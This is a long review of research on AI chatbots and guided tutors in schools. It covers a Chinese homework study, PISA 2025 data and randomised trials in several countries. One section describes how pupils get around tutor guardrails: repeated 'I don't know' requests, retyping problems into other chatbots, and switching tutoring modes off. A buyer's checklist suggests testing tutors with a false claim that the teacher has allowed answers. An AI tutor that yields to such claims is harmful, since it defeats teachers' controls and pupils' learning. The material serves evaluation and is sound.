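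Some of the data look strange for ordinary school records. Homework time ran from when a pupil opened an assignment until they submitted it, so it should have included breaks such as dinner, but no pupil's monthly average was above 83 minutes. About three-quarters of families had a recorded income below 1,000 yuan a month (roughly $140), although the county's GDP per person was nearly $6,000 a year. A reader of the Cognitive Resonance essay also noticed that AI users' homework times had two peaks. The researchers attribute the second peak to new users who had not yet learned to use AI fully. These oddities don't show that the result is wrong, but another team should check the raw data.

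#### Whether study time should be held constant

Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that AI is not the real problem, because AI users do as well as non-users who study for the same length of time. Cognitive Resonance replies that comparing pupils with equal study time removes the main finding, since AI is what cut the study time. The reply is right about the overall effect of giving teenagers a chatbot. Richards's comparison addresses whether an hour of homework with AI can be as useful as an hour without it, and for some pupils it apparently can. But David Strömberg told Cognitive Resonance that, among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, only four ever spent over 65 minutes on an assignment, so the study includes almost no long-term AI users who worked unusually hard.

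The direction of the result is credible because it agrees with the trial in Turkey, in which pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower without it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and results from one county are not enough to predict that a school's marks would fall by a fifth.

### What the county average should show

Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the county's average had fallen by 9.9% by June 2025, and by 3.4% over the two school years up to June 2024. The fall would have been 16% (0.8 × 20%) if all of the 80% of pupils who used AI had lost the full 20%, but many had started only recently.

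The researchers calculated these falls rather than observing them. They multiplied the estimated effect on each user by the share of pupils who used AI, so any error in that estimate carries into the average. The monthly exam scores could not easily show a fall for the whole county, because teachers write new papers each month and the scale sets the average for pupils not using AI at 100.

The June 2025 entrance exams give a rougher check. On the same scale the county averaged 95.6, so the whole group scored 4.4% below the non-users. That gap represents a fall only if the AI users would otherwise have scored as well as the non-users. A better test would be whether the county's scores had fallen relative to the rest of its province, where pupils sit the same papers, or whether scores had fallen further in places that took up AI faster. The study makes neither comparison.

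A 9.9% fall is about two-thirds of an SD in pupils' average scores. Cognitive Resonance puts the learning that American pupils lost in the pandemic at about 0.25 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading. To explain how a county could miss so large a fall, Strömberg and colleagues say that most of it was recent and that each teacher sees only one subject, where a drop of this size is not so rare. They find one in about 4% of the records of pupils without AI. Pupils and parents see all the marks, but may not connect a gradual decline with a tool that makes homework go well.

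Large populations elsewhere have not shown as big a drop. The comparison of American areas by ChatGPT use, described earlier, found no meaningful difference. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average science scores in OECD countries did not change between 2022 and 2025, while reading fell by 14 points and mathematics by 9. But reading scores had been falling since about 2012, and mathematics scores had dropped sharply after 2018. Scores also fell more among better-off pupils, who use AI more. This is consistent with AI doing some harm, though many other things changed over the same years.

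### PISA 2025 scores by type of use

PISA covers a much wider area than one county, but its evidence about cause is much weaker. The gap between users and non-users depends on what pupils used AI for. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), pupils who never or almost never drafted written assignments with AI averaged 509 in science, while those who did so every day or almost every day averaged 481. These averages allow for differences in family background. Across specific tasks in general, OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that non-users scored about 20 points higher than users.

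The pattern was different for pupils who used AI "to help me learn". According to Peoples Gazette (2026), weekly users scored around 500, which the OECD describes as similar to non-users. Pupils who used it twice a month or less and those who used it daily scored lower.

| Purpose | Pupils who never or almost never used AI | Pupils who did |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assignments | 509, the highest | Daily users 481 |
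| Summarising texts or researching a topic | The highest | Moderate users did better than both rare and daily users |
| "To help me learn" | About level with weekly users | Weekly users about 500; rarer and daily users lower |

PISA tests each pupil only once, with no earlier score for comparison, so its results do not establish that drafting with AI lowers a pupil's score by 28 points or that weekly study with it is harmless. A pupil who finds writing hard has more reason to get a chatbot to draft an essay, and would probably have scored below average without it. Similarly, pupils who use AI once a week to study may simply be well organised.

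Family background does not explain the gap. Since frequent users tend to be better off, allowing for background should make the gap wider.

Pupils who used AI to summarise a text no more than twice a year scored lower in science than those who did it every week. This is the best evidence that the scores partly reflect who chooses to use AI. Two summaries a year could hardly lower a pupil's score, and if they did, weekly use should lower it more. The rare users must have differed in other ways, and daily users may well have too. Daily users scored higher if their lessons regularly had them assess AI output.

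The OECD warns that its figures "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use". News reports were less careful. Hong (2026) wrote in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that the OECD had found that AI "has led to" a decline in skills and test scores, although the article later quotes the warning.

#### How the PISA gap compares with the Chinese estimate

The 28-point gap is about 0.28 standard deviations (SD), the unit needed to compare the two studies. In OECD countries, a pupil at the 90th percentile in science scores 258 points more than one at the 10th. That distance is 2.56 SD in a bell curve, so one SD is about 100 points. The OECD estimates that pupils of this age gain about 20 points in a school year, so 28 points is nearly a year and a half of progress.

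The Chinese fall of 1.4 SD is five times the PISA gap, but the comparison is unfair because the Chinese figure uses averages across subjects. The fall in mathematics alone, 0.84 SD, is three times the PISA gap. The entrance exams are a closer match because, like PISA, they cover years of learning and include pupils who started using AI recently. The fall for all users on those exams was 7%. Marks in a single subject typically had an SD of about 29 points, so 7 points is roughly 0.24 SD.

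The two figures agree partly by luck, since PISA compares daily users with non-users and the Chinese figure also covers light users. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove either one. But a loss of about a quarter of an SD fits stable national averages much better than a loss of 1.4 SD, and it would still be serious for the pupils affected.

### The McGill claim about Canadian teenagers

MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* (October 2026) attributes a similar finding to a professor at McGill University in Montreal. Its summary refers to "a new study" in which growing reliance on AI is "causing" teenagers to score worse on tests. Neither the headline nor the summary identifies the professor or the study, and no McGill study of AI and Canadian test scores is known to be their source. The article came out six weeks after the PISA results, so the professor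 may have been commenting on those, but this is a guess.

If PISA is the source, the word "causing" is wrong for Canada, as it is for everywhere else. Canadian pupils averaged 510 in science, well above the OECD average of 482. However, CMEC's *OECD REPORT RANKS CANADIAN STUDENTS AMONG TOP PERFORMERS GLOBALLY IN SCIENCE*, a statement from the country's education ministers, describes a gradual, long-term decline in scores.

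Canadian teachers report signs that pupils outsource homework to AI. *Survey reveals troubling effects of AI use in schools* (Zwaagstra and MacPherson, 2026) describes a poll of teachers of grades 6 to 12. In it, 79% had noticed that some pupils' take-home work was better than their work in class, and 91% of those teachers said the gap was growing. The poll recorded teachers' impressions, not test scores, so it cannot serve as the missing study behind the McGill claim. Until someone identifies that study, the claim should not count as separate evidence that AI lowers scores.

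## Choosing between a chatbot that answers and a tutor that guides

Pupils in the Chinese county chose whether to use AI, so it is hard to tell how much of their loss AI caused. A trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 assigned AI use at random and compared the two main kinds of tool, a general chatbot and a guided tutor.

### The Turkish trial

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the mathematics classes of nearly 1,000 pupils to three groups. The journal PNAS published the results in 2025.

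Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems with books and laptops closed. During practice, one group had a general chatbot, another had a guided tutor, and the control group had only textbooks and notes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with the control group | Exam score without AI, compared with the control group |
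|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guided tutor | +127% | About the same |

The percentage differences between the groups look large partly because the problems were hard. In the practice sessions, the control group earned about 28% of the marks, the chatbot group about 42% and the tutor group about 64%. In the exam, the control group scored about 32% and the chatbot group about 27%.

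Pupils with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as pupils with a textbook. They did no better in the exam, although the tutor avoided the chatbot's harm.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured immediate unaided performance. It cannot show whether the chatbot group would have caught up by the end of term, or fallen further behind after a year of practising this way.

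### How the Turkish tutor worked

Both tools ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and looked the same on screen, but they had different standing instructions. The researchers told the general chatbot little more than to help with the problem. For the guided tutor, teachers wrote out the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils usually make and a hint for each mistake. The researchers added all this to the tutor's instructions and told it to help without giving away the answer.

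For the play-ticket problem described earlier, such a note might contain the equation, the answer of 40 adults, the common mistake of expanding the bracket as 600 − *a*, and the hint "What does the 5 multiply?" A pupil who made that mistake would get the hint and try again.

Many pupils with the general chatbot asked for the answer. Pupils with the tutor more often typed in an attempt or asked about a particular step. They had less choice, since the tutor did not give them the answer when they asked for it.

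The general chatbot was also wrong about half the time, using a faulty method in about 42% of its answers and making an arithmetic error in another 8%. Its users got lower practice marks on the problems it tended to get wrong, which is consistent with copying. The tutor was given the teachers' solutions, so its errors mattered much less.

The tutor therefore differed from the chatbot both in withholding answers and in having correct solutions to work from, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so teachers' solutions probably improve accuracy less than they did in 2023. But a more accurate chatbot also makes copying more rewarding, which could worsen the harm.

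In surveys, pupils who used the general chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### A supervised tutor in UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a more recent trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini with further training for teaching. The trial took place on Eedi, an online mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option reflects a particular misconception. Google and Eedi ran the trial themselves, so they were testing their own products.

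The trial covered 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, one of three things happened:

- 91 pupils always got a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that wrong answer.
- The other 74 got a live text conversation. In some sessions, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages.
- In the rest of those pupils' sessions, LearnLM drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

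The model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructions to ask Socratic questions, which lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| Right on at least one later try in the unit | 87% | 95% | 95% |
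| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56% | 61% | 66% |

The last row is the most informative about learning, because pupils answered that question alone and it covered a new, related topic. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead over the pre-written hints is much more certain. However, one multiple-choice question soon after the help is a weak measure of transfer, and no group went without help.

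A qualified teacher supervised every message LearnLM sent, so the trial did not compare AI alone with human tutors. These supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. They edited the rest more heavily or rewrote them. Pacing was the most common reason, accounting for 44% of all edits, because LearnLM continued to ask questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on while the model kept asking them to explain it.

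Reviewers checked the AI messages that human tutors had changed and found only five factual errors and no harmful content. The review would not have caught errors in messages the tutors approved. An error rate close to this would still be far lower than the Turkish chatbot's. The bigger doubt is whether the results would hold without supervision, because the AI tutor would have sent pupils all the overlong questioning that the human tutors cut.

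### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

The largest trial comparing a guided tutor with ordinary teaching used Gemini's Guided Learning, the tutoring mode described earlier. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. The trial ran from October to December 2025, with eight weeks of lessons in each class.

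Teachers planned and led the AI lessons. They introduced the topic, had pairs of pupils use Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, held a class discussion and summed up. They also wrote the opening prompts that pupils typed. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, and the AI lessons replaced ordinary lessons, so both groups got the same amount of mathematics.

The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 SD higher on a test written by Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The estimate adjusts for earlier scores, which is sensible because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. Without that adjustment, the estimate is 0.22 SD, and chance could account for the difference between the classes.

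The gain was very uneven. In grade 8 it was about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without. Pupils who began one SD above the average in mathematics gained about 0.45 SD, but those who began one SD below gained only about 0.06. The researchers suspect that low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back. The tutor widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils in this study, which matters to any school that wants one to help pupils catch up.

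Google DeepMind led the collaboration, and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for disadvantaged learners, led the evaluation. Fab AI's *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement* set out the analysis plan in advance. The Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the work. Google was closely involved in the study of its own product, but the plan and the outside test left less room for favourable choices than a typical company study does.

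### An after-school programme in Nigeria

The World Bank's trial in Benin City used a general chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) used prompts to make it act as a tutor. Pupils started each session by typing in a prompt the researchers had written, which asked Copilot to teach the day's English topic with questions, exercises and feedback. After that they could ask what they liked while a teacher walked round the room. Nothing in the software prevented Copilot from giving answers.

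The programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with twelve 90-minute sessions. Pupils, typically aged 15, worked in pairs. Those who took part scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not. They also scored 0.21 SD higher in the school's end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions. The exam result is good evidence that pupils had not just learned what was on the researchers' test.

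The control group, however, got no programme. Pupils in the programme had up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher present, and that alone would presumably have produced some of the gain. A government can use the trial to judge whether the whole package is worth running, but the trial doesn't show whether a school should use AI or a good set of exercises in an after-school club.

Many pupils also missed the final test. Only 422 of the 657 pupils with a place in the programme took it (64%), and only 337 of the 671 without one (50%), so the two groups tested may no longer have been as similar as they were after random assignment. The researchers recalculated the overall effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils and still found a gain. But without the largest school, the effect on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The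 Mastercard Foundation provided funding.

### A tutor that chooses the next problem

A tutor that waits for questions depends on pupils asking good ones. Angel Chung, who led a trial in Taipei, points out in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* that learners often do not know what to ask. Her team, which included two of the researchers from the Turkish trial, tried to improve the practice pupils were given rather than their conversation with the tutor.

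Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave pupils at ten high schools a five-month course in the programming language Python, from January to June 2025. Everyone had the same tutor, which avoided giving answers until the pupil had made a substantial effort. Half the pupils worked through each topic's problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem in four steps:

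1. It estimated how well the pupil was doing on the topic, how fast they were improving and how far they could get.
2. After each problem, it updated the estimate from the number of serious attempts and the quality of the pupil's questions to the tutor.
3. It simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems.
4. It picked the sequence with the best predicted result and set the first problem in it.

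A pupil who solved a problem on the second attempt and asked why the code worked might therefore get a harder problem, while one who had made ten attempts and kept asking for the answer might not.

In a written exam without devices, pupils with the chosen problems scored 0.15 SD higher (plausible range about 0.02 to 0.28 SD). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Pupils with the chosen problems completed about as many problems as the others, but spent longer on them and asked the tutor better questions. The researchers think this extra effort explains the gain, but say they cannot prove it.

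The result covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who took part, because the researchers excluded those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose course was not comparable. All the pupils had volunteered, according to The Hechinger Report, so they may have been keener than an ordinary class. The Taipei City Government and the American Institute in Taiwan were partners in the trial. The Mack Institute, in *Enabling Personalized Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, lists the project as a research proposal it funded. The institute is part of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where some of the researchers work.

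#### What "months of schooling" means

Chung and colleagues write that 0.15 SD is equal to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. They assume that pupils in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which makes 0.15 SD between half and three-quarters of a year's gain.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on how much pupils are assumed to learn in a normal year. In Sierra Leone, the researchers converted 0.26 SD into 1.2 to 1.7 years, which implies a yearly gain of only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. At that rate, the Taipei result would equal about nine to twelve months of learning. De Simone and colleagues claim 1.5 to 2 years for the Nigerian programme, which fits the same slow rate if the gain is measured on the whole test, including the questions about AI. On English alone, the gain would be about 1.1 to 1.6 years, which is still an extraordinary claim for 18 hours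 of teaching.

These yearly rates also come from tests of general skills such as literacy, which improve slowly in people who can already read. Beginners in Python start from almost nothing and improve quickly. If beginners on the course improved by one SD in five months, a further 0.15 SD would equal about three weeks of progress, not six months. It would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile, which is a useful gain from reordering the homework, with no extra lessons or work for teachers.

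### Which designs researchers have compared

The trials cannot rank the tutors, because each compared its tutor with something different.

| Design choice | Compared with | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding answers, with teachers' solutions (Turkey) | A general chatbot | Avoided the 17% loss |
| The same tutor (Turkey) | Textbook and notes | No clear difference |
| Socratic conversation under supervision (UK) | Pre-written hints | 10 points better on the next topic |
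| The same conversation (UK) | A human tutor | 5.5 points better, but uncertain |
| Choosing the next problem (Taipei) | The same tutor with a fixed order | +0.15 SD |
| Teacher-led lessons with a tutor (Sierra Leone) | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Teacher-led sessions with a prompted chatbot (Nigeria) | No extra sessions | +0.24 SD in English |

Only the Taipei trial changed a single feature of an AI tutor and kept everything else the same, so it gives the clearest evidence for any one design choice, even though its effect is the smallest of the three reported in standard deviations. It cannot show whether the tutor itself helped, because every pupil had it.

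The case for withholding answers rests mainly on evidence from Turkey, where it clearly worked better than giving answers but not better than working without AI. This result seems to be common. A Star-Telegram article reports that tutors designed not to give away answers have not consistently done better than learning without AI. Withholding answers stops pupils from skipping the work, but it doesn't ensure that they learn from it.

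Evidence for Socratic questioning is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the UK trial, LearnLM's pupils got both Socratic questions and a conversation that responded to them, while the other group got a single fixed message, so a tutor that gave clear explanations might have done as well. To find out, researchers need to give two groups the same model, set to question one group and explain to the other. Andrea Blasco and Vicky Charisi set up a similar experiment with school pupils, comparing Socratic and non-Socratic chatbots, but none of the larger trials above did so. The UK supervisors' edits suggest that a good tutor also stops asking questions at the right point.

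None of these trials compared the same tutor with and without a teacher in the room. The two that reported the largest gains in standard deviations both had a teacher present, structured lessons and pupils working in pairs. In the mathematics meta-analysis by Strohmaier and colleagues, AI also did far better as a supplement to teaching than as a replacement. The Sierra Leone researchers describe their intervention as an integrated approach in which the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini, so a school that buys the software but leaves out the lesson planning should not expect the same result.

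### How pupils get round the guardrails

A tutor that guides can refuse to give the answer and still reveal most of the solution. Chung and colleagues describe a pupil in Taipei who had to write code to check whether a number is odd. The pupil said they had no idea, and the tutor gave a hint about remainders. The pupil then guessed that the code needed an "if" statement, and the tutor confirmed it. When the pupil asked for the answer, the tutor refused and asked what they had tried. By then the pupil knew both main parts of the solution without having worked out either. Pupils who learn that saying "I don't know" gets them another hint can collect a solution piece by piece.

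The Taipei platform also blocked copying and pasting to make it harder for pupils to take a problem to another chatbot. They could still retype the problem or photograph it with a phone. Some of the pupils the researchers excluded for suspected cheating may have done this, but the paper does not break down the cases by method.

Pupils in Sierra Leone rarely looked for shortcuts. Conversations in which they mainly sought solutions made up 25% of messages in the first week and about 5% over the whole trial. Gemini gave a direct solution in only about 2% of its messages. These figures are approximate because a Gemini model classified the data, but the fall after the first week suggests that pupils learned what the tool would and would not do.

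They also had little opportunity to do otherwise, because Google had locked their accounts to Guided Learning, they shared a device with a partner, and a teacher was walking round. Common Sense Media's testers could switch the mode off, and it gave them finished homework even when it was on. A school whose pupils have ordinary Gemini accounts is not using the product as the trial tested it.

At home, none of these controls can stop a pupil from opening ChatGPT in another tab. Most pupils who use AI for schoolwork already use a general chatbot, and the Chinese panel study shows how attractive faster homework is. A guided tutor is therefore safest in a supervised lesson. For homework, it helps pupils who want to learn but does little to stop those who just want to finish from using a chatbot instead. A teacher can reduce the temptation by giving few or no marks for the homework and having pupils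 answer a short question on it without help the next day.

### What a buyer should require

Schools in England can start with the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which sets out product safety standards, mainly for suppliers. The department first published them in January 2025, and the version of 19 January 2026 added a section on cognitive development that deals directly with the problem in the Turkish trial. Schools can check a product against much of it in half an hour with a pupil account.

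| Standard (January 2026) | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Hints or partial steps first, not full solutions by default | Upload a real worksheet and ask for all the answers |
| A full solution only after a genuine attempt | Type "I don't know" five times, then a nonsense attempt |
| Friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from coaching to a mode that gives answers more readily | Try to leave the tutoring mode |
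| Reports to teachers on how often pupils ask the tool to do their thinking, and how long they use it | Ask to see the teacher's report on the session just completed |
| Protection against attempts to reprogram the tool | Tell it that the teacher has allowed answers today |
| Enough testing of each new model before release | Ask which model it uses now and how the supplier will announce a change |
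| Robust and transparent evidence for any claims | Ask for the full report of the trial, not a summary |

A maths teacher should do the first two checks with problems from the current scheme of work, and an English teacher should use an essay question. A tutoring chatbot can refuse to solve an equation more easily than it can detect when its feedback on an essay has turned into writing the essay.

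Two of the standards need some judgement. The department says tools should not give complete worked examples by default. But experiments by the psychologist John Sweller and others have shown that pupils who are new to a topic often learn more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with a problem they don't know how to start. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge. A buyer should ask whether teachers can turn worked examples on for the first lesson of a topic and off for practice.

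Reports on cognitive offloading can also mislead. The standards treat pasting text into an answer box as a sign of offloading, so a report could flag a pupil who drafts an essay in a word processor and pastes it in, but would miss one who copies out ChatGPT's answer by hand. Teachers should use the reports to decide whom to talk to, and judge learning from work done without AI.

The standards are guidance, but suppliers may soon have to prove that they meet official requirements. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that ministers announced a government-run certification scheme on 10 November 2026 and may make it compulsory if too few suppliers join. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026). A contract signed now should therefore require the supplier to meet later versions of the standards too.

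The government's messages about AI in schools have been somewhat inconsistent. A week after that announcement, the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, 2026, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*). But the department has also been preparing an AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils, so he presumably meant general chatbots. Human tutors have asked the department to consult them before it introduces the programme, because they fear that the tools will lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

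A product could meet every cognitive standard and still teach pupils nothing extra. The Turkish tutor gave hints, withheld answers and used solutions that teachers had checked, and its pupils did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence of learning as well as a certificate:

- a trial of the same product, with the same settings and the same amount of teacher involvement that the school plans
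- pupils of a similar age and starting level, with separate results for weaker pupils
- a comparison group that spent as long on the subject
- a test without AI, preferably weeks later, that the supplier did not write
- the number of pupils who started, and how many took the final test

Suppliers will often fall short on one or two of these points, and a small, honest trial is better than none. The amount of teacher involvement matters most, because the gains in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and the UK all came with a teacher or tutor on hand. Many schools will want pupils to use a guided tutor alone at home, but none of the trials above compared this with homework done without AI.

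## Using AI in reading, argument and inquiry

A teacher can set an AI maths tutor to give no help until the pupil has typed in an equation. Reading a source, arguing a case and researching an open question have no such obvious checkpoint, so the teacher has to decide beforehand which part pupils will do without AI. This is usually the part where pupils put the material together themselves. A chatbot can do that part in seconds, but it can also help pupils prepare for it or improve the result.

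### Reading a difficult text

Pupils learn to read analytically by deciding which points matter and connecting points from different paragraphs. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the five key points of a chapter no longer has to decide which points matter. Asking it to explain a term such as "sanction" leaves that decision to the pupil, who then has a better chance of making it well.

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, report the English trial mentioned earlier, which compared using a chatbot with taking notes. Pupils aged 14 and 15 in seven schools read two history passages of nearly 400 words, one about apartheid and the other about the Cuban missile crisis, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. They all studied one passage with a chatbot alone. For the other, 184 pupils took notes without AI, while 160 had both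 the chatbot and a notepad. Three days later, all the pupils sat a surprise test.

| Test after three days (maximum mark) | Notes compared with chatbot alone | Chatbot and notes compared with chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (12) | 4.9 and 4.0 (+0.38 SD) | 4.1 and 3.8 (+0.14 SD) |
| Facts from the passage (20) | 10.8 and 8.8 (+0.44 SD) | 9.7 and 9.0 (+0.13 SD) |
| Everything the pupil could recall (50) | 5.4 and 4.3 (+0.21 SD) | 4.2 and 4.3 (no clear difference) |

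The comprehension questions come closest to testing analytical skill, because pupils had to connect several parts of the passage and work out what it implied. The effects are measured in standard deviations (SDs) of the difference between each pupil's two scores, so they are only roughly comparable with other effects in SDs.

Despite these results, more of the pupils who had tried both preferred the chatbot (42%) than preferred notes (27%). The rest had no preference or were unsure. Among pupils who compared the chatbot alone with the chatbot and notes together, half preferred the combination and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The most common reason for preferring the chatbot alone was that it did the work.

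Combining note-taking with the chatbot helped only a little, probably because many pupils did not write their own notes. In a quarter of cases, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in the notes also appeared in the chatbot's replies. For 16% of pupils, the figure was above 90%, which means they had pasted in nearly everything.

No group only read the passage, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot did any harm or was just less useful than notes. The test covered only the passages, but pupils asked for background or further explanation, such as Nelson Mandela's life story, in 46% of their messages, so some may have learned things that were not tested. Pupils were also more used to taking notes than to studying with AI, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an old model even in 2024. A current model would explain apartheid better, but its summaries would be just as easy to paste. Eight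 of the twelve researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain a result that favoured notes.

Kreijkes and colleagues recommend that pupils read the text and use the chatbot to clarify it, then close the chatbot and write notes on their own. The trial did not test this order, but it would prevent copying from the chatbot. Reading the text once before opening the chatbot also makes sense, since a few pupils in the trial did not know what to ask, though a pupil who cannot follow the text at all may need a simpler version first.

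### Writing an argument

A pupil who writes an argument has to choose a claim, find evidence for it, explain why the evidence supports it, and revise the argument when someone finds a flaw. A pupil who gets feedback on their own draft still has to build the argument and has a reason to revise it. If AI writes the draft, the pupil may neither build the argument nor revise it.

#### Feedback on the pupil's own draft

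In an early school trial of chatbot feedback, published in 2024, Jennifer Meyer and colleagues had 459 upper-secondary pupils in Germany write an argumentative essay and then revise it. Some pupils got comments from GPT-3.5, and the others revised without any. Pupils who got comments improved their essays by 0.19 standard deviations more than the others. They were also more motivated and felt more positive about the task.

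Those pupils could see the comments as they revised, so the trial measured their performance with help. It does not show that their next essay was better. It also does not compare the chatbot with a teacher, because the other pupils got no feedback.

The Brazilian trial mentioned earlier did test unaided writing. Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva gave final-year pupils in state schools a program that marked practice essays for the national university entrance exam. One version gave automatic marks and comments, and the other added comments from human markers. Both produced a small gain, about 0.09 SD, on an essay that pupils wrote without the program. Part of the gain may have come from extra practice, since pupils with the program wrote more essays. Adding human markers did not measurably improve scores, which is encouraging for schools that cannot afford them.

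The program's comments were much cruder than a current chatbot's. In 2024, Jacob Steiss and colleagues compared comments from an early version of ChatGPT with those of trained markers on the same history essays by American secondary pupils. The markers' comments were better on four of five measures of quality. A teacher with 30 essays to mark may not reach that standard, and the models have improved a great deal since.

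How a pupil words the request also matters. If a pupil makes the earlier argument that phone bans raise exam results, a chatbot can usefully ask how the schools with bans performed before the bans, and leave the pupil to work out what follows. Rewriting the sentence as "phone bans may be associated with higher results" corrects the error, but the pupil may not know what the error was.

#### Letting AI write the draft

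In the trial of 211 American undergraduates mentioned earlier, Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) studied the effects of letting students use AI as they liked. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers randomly chose which sessions allowed AI, but everyone could use a set text and ordinary websites. The students then took a test without AI. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI.

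Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second, a week later. The essays they wrote without AI were 0.24 SD better. Chance could explain the difference in essays and, less easily, the difference on the second test. The Stanford review described earlier reported no gain in the overall quality of these essays, evidently because it used an earlier version of the analysis.

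The first test result is less reliable than it looks because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Excluding those who admitted breaking the rules reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results do not have this problem.

The researchers then read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI.

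| Use of AI | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Test straight after | Unaided essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor, mainly to explain | 61% | +0.09 SD | +0.34 SD | +0.23 SD | +0.24 SD |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 SD | +0.58 SD | +0.25 SD | +0.28 SD |
| To do the writing | 9% | +1.50 SD | +0.29 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.24 SD |

Students who had AI write their essays handed in by far the best work, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who used it as a tutor handed in ordinary essays and kept most of their test gains. A teacher who marked only the first essay would therefore have favoured the students whose advantage did not last.

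This contrast is the trial's best-known result but also its weakest. Students chose how to use AI, and those who let it write may have cared less about the topic. About 70 of the 107 students allowed AI used the ChatGPT account provided, so the 9% who let it write were only six or seven people. Their score of −0.24 SD on the later test could easily be due to chance. Students who used AI for both purposes did at least as well later as those who used it only as a tutor, so asking for some text may do little harm if the student also asks for explanations.

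Experiments that steer people towards one way of using AI give firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same tool and the researchers randomly assigned how each person was steered. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. These include the reading trial and the Turkish mathematics trial. In one of the other two, written guidance made learners paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Advice about good use can therefore change behaviour without improving learning, and a rule built into the task is probably safer.

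Writing a single essay with AI is unlikely to damage anyone's skill. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, 50 undergraduates wrote one essay with or without AI, then another without it two weeks later. The AI group averaged 6.5 on the second essay and the others 6.2, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The greater danger for pupils, as the Chinese homework study suggests, is having AI write every essay for a year.

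The undergraduates also worked in a supervised room, where they gained little by finishing early. Contractor and Reyes point out that students elsewhere may use AI to save time, and that their total learning then depends on how they spend the time they save.

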